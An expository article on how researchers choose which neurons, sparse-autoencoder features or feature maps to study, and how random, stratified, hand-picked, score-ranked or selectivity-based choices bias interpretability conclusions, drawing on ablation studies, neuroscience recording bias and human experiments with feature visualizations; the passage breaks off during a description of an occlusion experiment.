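# Which internal units get studied and how that choice biases interpretability conclusions

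## Units inside a network and how a sample of them is drawn

Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines mechanistic interpretability as the part that examines a model's internal computations to work out how the model produces its behaviour. Researchers usually divide the network into units, internal parts that they can study one at a time, and ask what each unit responds to and what it does. A large network has far more units than anyone can examine, so nearly every study reports on a selection of them. A study's conclusions about the whole network, or about the method that produced the units, therefore depend partly on how the researchers chose them.

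### Neurons, feature maps, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in layers. At each token, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. A neuron is one coordinate of that vector, and its activation is that coordinate's value on a particular input. A value near zero means the neuron hardly responds, and a large positive value means it responds strongly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a one-layer model with 512 neurons, while OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* studies a version of GPT-2 with 307,200.

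Many image networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer moves a small filter across the picture and records how strongly each position matches it. The resulting grid of responses is called a feature map, and researchers treat it as one unit because the same filter produces the whole grid. One layer of the image classifier Inception-v1 has 480 feature maps, judging by *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), in which a dictionary 16 times as wide as the layer has 7,680 entries.

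Neurons make awkward units because many of them are polysemantic: they respond to several things with no obvious connection. One neuron in the model of Bricken and colleagues responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that the network stores more concepts than it has neurons, so that each concept is spread over many neurons and each neuron takes part in many concepts. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. In the notation of Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, with *x* for the activation vector, the encoder and the decoder are

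$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *f(x)*, and the function σ sets most of its entries to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining entry by its own direction, a column of *W_dec*, and adds up the results. If only entries 12 and 407 are active, with values 3 and 0.5, the reconstruction is three times direction 12 plus half of direction 407, plus a constant. Training pushes the reconstruction towards *x* while keeping the number of active entries small. An entry together with its direction is called a feature, and the entry's value is the feature's activation.

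*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that interpretability researchers call "features", including single neurons and parts of circuits, and identifies the SAE sense as the dominant one today. Lieberum and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by calling the learned units "latents".

*Gemma Scope* is a collection of feature dictionaries, called sparse autoencoders (SAEs), that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. Each SAE covers one location in one layer, and the smallest have 16,384 features. At five minutes per feature, a person would need about 1,370 hours, or 34 working weeks, to study one of the smallest SAEs. The main release has more than 400 SAEs and more than 30 million features, which would take over a thousand working years at the same pace, though many of the features probably overlap.

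A circuit is a set of connected units that together carry out one computation. Barez and colleagues define it as a part of the network's computational graph in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the paths along which information flows between them. In a well-known example, two attention heads (components that move information from one token to another) work together to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the text will continue as it did then. A large network has too many candidate circuits to list, since even a hundred units have more than 10³⁰ subsets. Researchers normally start from a behaviour and search for the circuit that produces it.

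Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, argue that researchers should treat their choice of unit type as a hypothesis to test, because someone who inspects neurons one by one may miss a computation that is spread over a whole population of them.

### How researchers examine a single unit

The oldest method is to look at top-activating examples. The researcher runs a large dataset through the network, records the unit's activation on every input, and reads the few inputs with the highest values. If these are all strings of DNA, the researcher labels the unit "DNA".

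Automated interpretability scoring uses a language model instead of a human reader to describe a unit and test the description. In OpenAI's original procedure, GPT-4 read text snippets together with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description. It then predicted the neuron's activations on text from the description alone, and the score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced versions that require less computation. In detection, the language model picks out the sentences on which the feature is active. In fuzzing, it judges whether the highlighted tokens are the ones that activate the feature. In SAEBench, a widely used benchmark, the language model guesses whether the feature is active in each of a number of new texts, and the score is the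 fraction of correct guesses (*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, 2025).

Ablation means switching a unit off, usually by setting its activation to zero, and measuring what changes. Bricken and colleagues set a feature to zero throughout a text and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting each token. Ablation tests whether the model's output depends on a unit's activity, whereas top-activating examples show what that activity correlates with.

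Steering changes a unit's activation to change what the model writes. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) pass an activation vector through the encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), find the largest activation in the output, and add a multiple of it to the chosen feature. They then decode the result and let the model continue from it. If the feature represents hair and the intervention works, the model starts writing about hair.

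### Population, sampling frame and selection rule

Survey statistics has terms for reasoning from a part to a whole, and they apply to networks with little change. The population is all the units a claim is about. The sampling frame is the list of units a study could have sampled. The selection rule is the procedure researchers use to choose which units on that list to study or show.

The sampling frame often differs from the population. Of the 4,096 features in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues analysed most closely, 168 were dead, meaning they were active on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one example in a million. The team excluded both groups from its later analyses, leaving a frame of 3,636 features. This is sensible, since nobody can describe a feature that never fires, but percentages calculated afterwards are shares of those 3,636 features,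 and readers can easily mistake them for shares of the whole dictionary.

The frame can also depend on the text researchers use. When Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text through SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features never fired on average. On a dataset closer to the SAEs' training data, only 1% never fired. A study that requires a minimum number of activating examples would therefore draw from quite different lists of features in the two cases, even though the dictionary is the same.

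A study also needs a quantity to estimate. A study of how interpretable a set of features is could estimate their average interpretability score, the share of them that score above some threshold, or the share of the model's activity that the interpretable ones account for, and these can differ widely. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit component's importance to a behaviour as an average over all the inputs that call for the behaviour. It notes that researchers estimate this average from a finite dataset and seldom report how uncertain the estimate is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for treating all interpretability methods as statistical estimators, partly because several of them yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

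A good sample of units supports conclusions only about the network it came from. Generalising from one model to others is a separate problem, which Trott (2025) discusses in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*. The population in that case consists of models, and nobody has worked out what a representative sample of them would look like.

### Selection rules in use

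In a random draw, every unit in the sampling frame has a known chance of selection, usually an equal one. Arad and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, for a total of 2,600 from the smaller model and 4,200 from the larger. Because they drew from each layer separately, their sample is also stratified by layer.

Stratified samples more often group units by activation frequency, the share of inputs or tokens on which a unit is active. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a protein-structure model, draws 50 features from each of three frequency bins. The bins run from the 20th to the 60th percentile of activation frequency, so the rarest fifth of the features and the most frequent two fifths could not be selected. Stratifying guarantees that each group is represented, but an estimate for the whole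 dictionary must then weight each group's result by its share of the features. Suppose that 80% of a dictionary's features fire rarely and 20% fire often, and that a researcher draws 50 of each and finds 40 of the rare ones and 10 of the frequent ones interpretable. In the sample, 50% of the features are interpretable, but the estimate for the dictionary is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%.

Researchers hand-pick units that they find clear, surprising or useful for making a point. This is fine for an existence claim, because one well-documented DNA feature shows that DNA features exist, but it is little evidence about the thousands of other features. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of the field, calls cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and recommends that work on circuits also try to explain neurons sampled at random or chosen because they are difficult. It also raises the concern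 that showcases steer the field towards methods that work only on simple parts of a network.

Some researchers score every unit and study only those with the highest scores. This rule is explicit and repeatable, so it looks more objective than hand-picking, but any gap in what the score measures carries over to the sample. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons more strictly and found that even the most confident ones had high error rates.

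Task-driven selection picks units because they predict or affect performance on a chosen task. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which examines models deliberately trained to have a quirk, uses a loose form of it. From a dictionary of 16,384 features on one layer, the study keeps at most the 150 that respond most strongly to a set of prompts, under 1% of the total. Task-driven selection is the obvious way to find the parts of a network that matter for one behaviour, and random sampling would be of little use for that purpose.

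Cost alone determines some samples. The forum post *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* scored only the first 40 to 150 features in each dictionary because scoring was expensive. The order of features in a learned dictionary is usually arbitrary, so the first hundred may be as good as a random hundred. But some older methods sort their directions by importance, so the first hundred are the most important ones.

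*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows how much the sampling rule can matter. Delisle and Tan tested whether features recur when an SAE is retrained from a different random start, and ranked the features' importance by how much damage ablating them did. In five language models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with 19 to 27 expected for 50 features chosen at random. A researcher who studied only the important features would have concluded that these dictionaries were almost entirely irreproducible. Delisle and Tan attribute the gap to a few extremely large activations, which each run reconstructs from a different set of features. In two Gemma models, where such activations dominate less, the important features recurred more often than the rest.

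### Selecting the inputs

Researchers have to select inputs as well as units, because they study a unit by observing its behaviour on certain inputs. Even a random sample of features can give a distorted picture if they examine every feature in it on unusual inputs.

Top-activating examples are unusual by definition. Bricken and colleagues observed that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning when one reads only their strongest examples, and that their other meanings appear at lower activations. They therefore divided the range between zero and each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and drew examples from all of them. The work was slow, and the only human rater got through 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same problem about a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet known as the Golden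 Gate Bridge feature. Its strongest examples are about the bridge, but most of the time it is active, the text is unrelated to the bridge.

Automated scores have this problem twice, since someone must choose examples for writing the description and for testing it. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from the strongest examples tend to be concise and specific but miss much of what activates the feature. Spreading the examples over the whole range of activation strengths can make the description too broad to mean anything. The mix of test texts also affects the score. If a feature is active in one text in a thousand and the test uses random texts, a language model that always answers "inactive" is right 99.9% of the time.

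### Ten features and three answers

An invented dictionary of ten features illustrates both stages. The score is the share of correct predictions on a test of texts drawn from the feature's whole activation range. Half the texts are active and half inactive, so guessing gives 0.50. The last column is the rise in the model's prediction error after ablation, in arbitrary units. A feature counts as interpretable if it scores at least 0.80.

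| Feature | Strongest examples | Score | Damage when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | DNA sequences | 0.95 | 1 |
| B | Hebrew text | 0.95 | 1 |
| C | legal citations | 0.90 | 2 |
| D | closing brackets in code | 0.85 | 4 |
| E | days of the week | 0.80 | 2 |
| F | bridges | 0.60 | 3 |
| G | apologies | 0.60 | 5 |
| H | no clear pattern | 0.55 | 6 |
| I | no clear pattern | 0.50 | 9 |
| J | no clear pattern | 0.50 | 8 |

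Half of the features are interpretable, and the average score is 0.72. Suppose now that a researcher has time for three.

If the researcher keeps the best scorers, the sample is A, B and C. All three are interpretable, and their average is 0.93. If the researcher ranks features by ablation to find the ones the model depends on most, the sample is H, I and J. None of them is interpretable, and their average is 0.52, barely better than guessing. Random draws of three give the right answer on average, but one draw in twelve contains only interpretable features and one in twelve contains none.

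A larger random sample would shrink that error. Sampling more features would not quickly correct the bias in the other two rules. The five best scorers are still all interpretable, while only feature D is interpretable among the five features with the largest ablation effects.

The choice of inputs also affects how many features count as interpretable. Features F and G each have an obvious theme in their strongest examples, and they score low only because the test also includes weaker activations, where the theme disappears. If the researcher tested each feature only on its strongest examples, F and G might well score 0.90, and seven of the ten features would count as interpretable instead of five, even though the researcher had examined the entire dictionary.

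## Neurons studied because they are selective

Long before researchers studied artificial networks, neuroscientists had to choose which brain cells to study, because an electrode records only a few at a time. Much of the classic work on vision relies on cells that were easy to find and responded clearly to a picture. Researchers who study image networks have often favoured similar units, which respond strongly to a single class of image, such as waterfalls, and weakly to everything else. In both fields, researchers later asked how much these units reveal about the rest of the system.

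### Which brain cells an electrode finds

Olshausen's slides *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?* (2004) list three kinds of neuron that recordings favour in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes: those with large electrical spikes, those that respond to the test images, and those that fire often. The slides accompanied a book chapter he wrote with David Field, which they later revised as *How Close Are We to Understanding V1?* (2005).

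The bias comes from the way researchers search, which selects active cells even if the researchers have no preference for them. A neuron signals by firing spikes, brief electrical pulses that a nearby electrode can detect. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* describes the traditional method, in which the researcher slowly pushes a single metal electrode through the cortex and looks for vigorous spiking. A neuron that fires once a minute will probably be quiet while the tip goes past. A neuron with small spikes may be lost in the background noise, and the researcher has little reason to keep recording from one that doesn't respond to the test images.

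Olshausen illustrated the effect of firing rates with an exponential distribution, in which most neurons fire rarely and a few fire a great deal. Suppose that the average rate is *m* and that researchers overlook every neuron firing below a threshold *t*. Then

$$\text{share of neurons recorded} = e^{-t/m}$$

$$\text{average rate among recorded neurons} = m + t$$

If neurons average one spike per second and researchers record only those that fire faster than that, they record 37% of the neurons, which average two spikes per second, twice the true average.

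Olshausen estimated that researchers miss 5–10% of V1 neurons because their spikes are small, 5–10% because they do not respond to the stimuli, and 50–60% because they rarely fire. These add up to 60–80%, less any overlap, so Olshausen called it "generous" to say that researchers had adequately sampled 40% of the population. The 85% in the title is higher than the 60% left unsampled because Olshausen also doubted that existing models explained the sampled neurons. Researchers had mostly tested those neurons one at a time with bars, spots and gratings, although ongoing activity in the surrounding population could account for 80% of the variance in a single neuron's response. All of these figures are rough, and the 50–60% estimate seems to depend on an assumed distribution of firing rates, since nobody had counted the missing neurons.

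Later researchers agreed that recordings were missing neurons but disagreed about how many. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* estimates that about a hundred neurons are within range of an electrode tip, while recordings from a single channel usually identify fewer than ten. Neurons that almost never fire could explain the gap, but so could tissue damage from the electrode or electrical insulation by the probe. At the high end, Shoham and colleagues suggested that more than 90% of cortical neurons are silent. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* notes that optical methods find about 50% of neurons active, while electrical methods find under 10%. The expected number of neurons also depends on how far away an electrode can detect a spike, and the paper proposes that this distance varies with the neuron's shape and the probe's angle.

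A more direct test needs a way to find neurons that does not depend on their firing. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* used one in the rat dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. The researchers placed the electrode beside a cell and could inject current to confirm that a silent cell was there. Of 190 recordings during exploration, 163 (86%) came from silent neurons. A conventional search would have missed most of these cells, although the figure does not apply to V1 because the dentate gyrus is known for sparse activity.

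According to *Sharing neurophysiology data from the Allen Brain Observatory*, the Allen Institute for Brain Science used standardised methods to image more than 63,000 neurons in six areas of the mouse visual cortex, whereas much of the foundational work had used stimuli that researchers tuned by hand to each neuron. Technology Networks' *Nine out of ten visual neurons don't work the way we thought* reported the main result, that cells of the classic kind are a small minority. Saskia de Vries, who led the study, said that the earlier work was not "all a big mistake". The old descriptions still held for the classic cells but did not fit most of the cortex.

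Newer equipment reduces the bias but does not remove it. *More than expected* studied a relay station between the monkey's eye and its cortex, using electrodes with many recording channels. It still listed preferences for neurons with large spikes, high firing rates and visual responsiveness as hard to avoid.

### The class selectivity index

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network, but they still decide which units are interesting enough to study. Selective units are an obvious choice because they are easy to name.

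Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured selectivity with an index borrowed from neuroscience. They ran the test images through the network and calculated each unit's average activation for each class. For a feature map, they first averaged over all positions in the image. The index is

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{max} - \mu_{-max}}{\mu_{max} + \mu_{-max}}$$

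where μ_max is the average activation for the unit's favourite class and μ_−max is the average over all the other classes. A unit that responds equally to every class has an index of 0, and a unit that responds to only one class has an index of 1. If a unit averages 6 on pictures of dogs and 2 on pictures from the other nine classes, its index is (6 − 2)/(6 + 2), or 0.5.

An informative unit can have a low index. For example, a unit might average 6 on each of five animal classes and 0 on each of five vehicle classes. It separates animals from vehicles perfectly, but its average over the nine classes other than the top one is 24/9, or about 2.7, so its index is only 0.38. A researcher who kept only units above 0.4 would keep the dog unit and discard this one. The index also ignores the size of the response. A unit that averages 0.06 on dogs and 0.02 on everything else has the same index as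 the dog unit, 0.5, even if its activity is too weak to affect anything.

### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues tested this on three networks of increasing size: a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes (ImageNet). They ablated each unit and recorded how much the network's loss, a measure of its error, rose on test images. Because they included units across the whole range of selectivity, they could see whether ablating selective units raised the loss more than ablating the others, which a study of selective units alone could not have shown.

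In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and the damage from ablation was 0.095, close to zero, and many highly selective units had little impact when ablated. In the CIFAR-10 network the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. In the ImageNet network, ablating selective feature maps did no more damage than ablating unselective ones.

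Pooling the layers can make selective units look unimportant merely because they are in later layers, since selectivity rises with depth in these networks and ablation does more damage in early layers. When Morcos and colleagues calculated the correlation between selectivity and importance separately for each layer, early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship and later layers showed none. On this evidence, selectivity is a poor guide to importance, but the case that selective units do harm is weaker.

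The team repeated the analysis with mutual information, which counts units like the animal detector above as informative, and got similar results. They concluded that methods based on highly selective units, or on finding the ideal input for a unit, "may be misleading". They noted that they had measured selectivity only for classes, and that selectivity for simpler features, such as edge orientation, might behave differently.

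### Overall accuracy and the accuracy of one class

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the ablations and looked at each class separately. They used the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet18, trained on ImageNet and on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene.

One feature map in the Places version of AlexNet responds to beds. When Zhou and colleagues ablated it, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Ablating a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. In the last convolutional layer, ablating a unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points for over half of the units, but never changed overall accuracy by as much as one point.

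These losses barely change overall accuracy, which is an average over 365 classes with the same number of test images each. The losses on youth hostels and bedrooms together lower it by (23 + 15)/365, or about 0.1 points. Some classes also improve slightly after an ablation, which offsets part of the loss.

Zhou and colleagues confirmed the earlier finding that removing more selective units tended to hurt overall accuracy less. For the worst-hit class, however, removing more selective units did more damage. Both results can hold because overall accuracy averages over classes. In a network with 100 equally common classes, for example, removing a selective unit might lower accuracy by 20 points on one class and leave the others unchanged, which lowers overall accuracy by 0.2 points. Removing an unselective unit might lower accuracy by half a point on every class, and so by 0.5 points overall.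 The unselective unit then matters 2.5 times as much for overall accuracy but only a fortieth as much for the worst-hit class. Someone shrinking a network to save memory will probably care about overall accuracy, while someone who wants to know why the network recognises bedrooms needs the effect on the worst-hit class.

Reporting the worst of 365 classes inflates the damage, because the network will nearly always misclassify a few more images from some class, whatever the researcher removes. As a control, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations to obtain random directions, each a mixture of many units, and ablated those instead. They again took the worst of the same classes, but the loss was usually smaller than when they ablated single units, so chance cannot account for the whole effect.

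They also trained a simple classifier to predict, from a unit's selectivity for each class, which class would suffer most from the unit's removal. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 38% of the time, which is far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong more often than right. Naming a unit after the class it is most selective for is therefore a risky way to describe what it does.

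Training methods may have contributed to the difference in emphasis between the two papers. Morcos and colleagues generally trained their convolutional networks with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, and found that it lowers selectivity. Zhou and colleagues' basic AlexNet did not use it, and when they added it, individual units carried less information about particular classes. But they had already reproduced Morcos and colleagues' result on overall accuracy without it, so the main explanation is the choice of what to measure.

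*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found a similar mixture in its ablations: some units mattered for most classes, some for particular classes, and some for none. A sample of selective units would tend to miss the ones that matter for most classes. Such a sample can show what selective units respond to, but not, by itself, what the network relies on. To claim that selective units matter more than others, a researcher has to ablate some unselective ones too.

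### Several units at once

Ablating every unit one at a time can still mislead, because if two units carry the same information, removing either one does little and both look unimportant. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes work by Amjad and colleagues in which single-unit ablations confirmed that selectivity plays a weak role, but ablating many units together suggested that it was mildly beneficial.

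Zhou and colleagues also removed units in groups. For each scene class, they repeatedly ablated whichever unit's removal would most reduce accuracy on that class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made a negligible difference. Because they chose units for the damage their removal caused, these figures describe the most damaging groups and are little guide to the effect of removing a typical group.

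Neurons in the brain can carry information jointly even when none of them is selective on its own. Hu and colleagues cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex in which researchers excluded the individually selective neurons and could still read out the details of an animal's task from the remaining neurons.

### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation has a further limitation, because it removes a unit from a network that learned to work with that unit in place. It cannot show whether the network needed selective units to begin with. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, approached that question by changing the training. They added a term to the loss that the network tries to minimise:

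$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

Here μ_SI is the selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative α penalises it. They trained 20 copies of the network at each value of α, each from a different random initialisation.

ResNet18 trained ordinarily on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, had an average selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. Setting α to −1 lowered selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity fell to 0.12, about a third of its usual level, and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of ordinary training. Further reductions increasingly harmed accuracy only once selectivity fell below about 0.10.

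Lowering selectivity didn't improve accuracy in the other networks, but it did little harm. In a ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and cutting it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by about two points. A VGG16-style network lost half a point when they cut selectivity by a factor of five. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy much more. Accuracy in ResNet18 fell significantly at even the smallest positive α they tried, and at α = 5 it was about 25%.

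A network could avoid the penalty by moving its selectivity out of single units and into combinations of them. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combinations of units with the highest selectivity. These became less selective as the penalty grew, which suggests that the penalty reduced selectivity more generally. But in the last two convolutional layers the maximum selectivity hardly changed, perhaps because those layers are so close to the output, where the network has to separate the classes.

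These experiments show that an image network can classify well with little class selectivity. But the low-selectivity networks learned different solutions, so an ordinary network may still use the selective units it has. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* suggests that studying class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring" for understanding how networks function. That seems too strong for questions about a particular class, since the network got worse at recognizing youth hostels when Zhou and colleagues removed the bed unit.

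How important class-selective neurons appear also depends on when and how researchers measure their importance. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that class selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). It also describes a follow-up by Leavitt and Morcos in which more selective networks were more robust to adversarial attacks (small image changes designed to fool the network), while less selective networks were more robust to naturalistic distortions. A unit that seems unnecessary when a trained network is tested on clean images may have mattered earlier in training, or may matter for other images.

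### Selective units and the images that identify them

Even the list of selective units can depend on which images the researcher chooses. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) examined 35 trained image networks with a localizer, a standard set of pictures that neuroscientists use to find the brain regions that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. They then confirmed the preference on a separate set of pictures to guard against circular analysis. All the trained networks had selective units, while none of 20 untrained ones met the same standard.

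They compared the units with brain scans from eight people who had viewed 515 natural images. The pattern of responses across the images was nearly the same from person to person, with a median correlation of 0.98 in the face region after correction for noise. Even the best network's correlation with the human brain regions was 0.25 to 0.32 lower than the correlation between people, depending on the category. So units that pass the same test for preferring faces can respond quite differently to individual pictures.

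Dipani and Ratan Murty also tested whether the selective units were needed to predict activity in those brain regions. Removing them from a layer barely affected the predictions, while using them alone made the predictions substantially worse. Most of the useful information was therefore spread across units that a search for selectivity would have discarded. Hu and colleagues cite this study alongside Morcos and colleagues as evidence that selectivity is a poor predictor of importance for a task, but the test measured how well brain responses could be predicted, not how much the networks' own accuracy would fall without the selective units.

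When Dipani and Ratan Murty switched to another widely used localizer, they got very different subsets of selective units from the same networks. The mismatch with the brain remained, so that finding did not depend on which localizer they used. But a researcher who used only one localizer and wrote about "the face-selective units" of a network would have been describing units that another standard set of pictures would mostly not have selected.

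## Hand-picked and random feature maps compared in an image network

Researchers also hand-pick units whose pictures make sense to them, and critics have long suspected that these units are unusually clear. In one experiment on an image network, hand-picked units were at most slightly easier to understand than random ones, and the experiment's main finding held for both.

### Feature visualization

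Feature visualization makes an image that strongly activates a chosen unit. A program starts from random noise and calculates how changing each pixel would affect the unit's activation. It then adjusts the pixels slightly to raise the activation, and repeats these two steps hundreds or thousands of times. For a feature map, the program usually maximises the average activation over all positions in the image.

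Unlike a photograph, a synthetic picture supposedly contains only what the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, give the example of a unit that detects feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, so a viewer could not tell whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky.

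Plain optimisation produces noisy images, so researchers add constraints that make them look more natural. These constraints may also make a unit look more meaningful than it is, and selecting which units to show adds to the problem. Chris Olah and colleagues, who popularised the technique in 2017, published an overview of hand-picked feature maps. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had already asked in 2015 how well such appealing pictures represent the rest of a network.

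### Predicting which photograph excites a feature map

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) measured how much these pictures help people predict the behaviour of units in Inception-v1, the network that Olah and colleagues had studied.

Participants saw two new photographs in each trial, one that excited a feature map very strongly and one that excited it very little, and had to pick the first. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In most conditions, the photographs appeared between two sets of nine reference images, one set that strongly excites the feature map and one that excites it very little. These reference images were synthetic in some trials and photographs in others, and some trials had no reference images.

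In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images, 92% with photographs, and close to chance without reference images. On correct trials, they were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster than with synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues had included photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped more than the synthetic images.

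The second experiment had 23 participants, and the 10 experts among them did not do significantly better than the others. With the same arrangement of 18 reference images, accuracy was 72% for synthetic images and 91% for photographs. With a single strongly activating image, it was 64% and 73%.

### Nine hand-picked maps and 36 random ones

Inception-v1 has nine modules, and each sends its input through four parallel branches. Three branches are named after their filter sizes, and the fourth uses pooling, which summarises small neighbourhoods of the image. For the first experiment, Borowski and colleagues drew one feature map at random from every branch of every module, 36 in all. They added nine hand-picked maps, one per module. Seven came from the overview by Olah and colleagues, which had no suitable map for the last two modules, so Borowski and colleagues chose those two themselves.

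Participants did slightly better on the hand-picked maps, but the difference was not statistically significant for either type of reference image (p = .59 for photographs and p = .18 for synthetic images). When Borowski and colleagues pooled the two types in an analysis of variance, hand-picking had a significant effect (F(1,9) = 6.14, p = .035). They concluded that any effect is small.

These results are compatible. Pooling doubles the number of answers per participant, which reduces the noise, so the pooled test could detect a small real advantage that the separate tests miss. But the pooled test assumes normally distributed errors, which the separate tests do not, and p = .035 is fairly weak evidence in a paper with many other comparisons.

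The main finding, that participants scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images, held for both hand-picked and random maps. Every participant judged every map with both types of image, so a map that is easy with either type raises both scores and leaves the gap between them roughly unchanged. If hand-picking did distort the gap, it probably favoured synthetic images, because Olah and colleagues chose the maps for an overview of synthetic images.

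### How large a difference the experiment could have missed

Each participant judged the nine hand-picked maps once per type of image, which gives 90 answers on hand-picked maps and 360 on random ones. At 82% accuracy, the difference in accuracy between hand-picked and random maps has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. The experiment would probably have detected a true 15-point advantage for hand-picked maps, but could easily have missed a 5-point advantage. With photographs, accuracy was about 92%, so accuracy on hand-picked maps could not have been more than about 8 points higher.

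The tests also treat the ten participants as the sample, hence the 9 in F(1,9). A significant result therefore suggests that other people would also find these nine maps easier than these 36. It does not establish that hand-picked maps in general are easier, because for that question the sample is nine maps, however many people look at them. For their 2023 comparison of networks, Zimmermann and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 86 units per network to detect a ten-point difference reliably. They used a strict significance threshold, but nine is far below any similar requirement. A pilot for *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that testing more features stabilised a model's average score more than testing each feature more often.

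Branch may also affect the comparison, because all nine hand-picked maps came from the pooling branch, whereas only nine of the 36 random maps did. The comparison understates the benefit of hand-picking if pooling maps are harder than average and overstates it if they are easier. A better design would have matched each hand-picked map with several random ones from the same branch and module.

The photographs participants chose between were also extreme. For each map, the high-activation photograph came from the top 110 of 50,000 and the low-activation one from the bottom 20. Borowski and colleagues used extreme photographs to measure the best performance people could achieve, and warned that results might differ with less extreme images. An easy test can hide a difference between hand-picked and random maps, because people may pass it with only a rough idea of what a unit does.

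Participants may even pass the test without knowing what excites the unit. Some told Borowski and colleagues that they worked by elimination, choosing the other photograph when one clearly resembled the weakly activating images. Colin and colleagues tested how well people could do this by replacing the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the activation range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Guessing would have given 50%, but participants scored 60.0% on units from the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 53.6% on units from ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. In the 2023 comparison, participants had scored higher on ResNet-50, by 83% to 80%. Relative to the new baselines, they did better on ViT-B/32, with a gain of 27 points against 23 for ResNet-50.

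Elimination could affect the comparison of hand-picked and random maps in the same way. If it helps people more on unclear maps, where they have few other clues, it would make random maps look closer to hand-picked ones than they are.

### Covering part of a photograph

Someone could tell which of two very different photographs activates a unit without knowing what in the photograph activates it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) therefore made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered part of each with a plain square. They placed the square where it reduced the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

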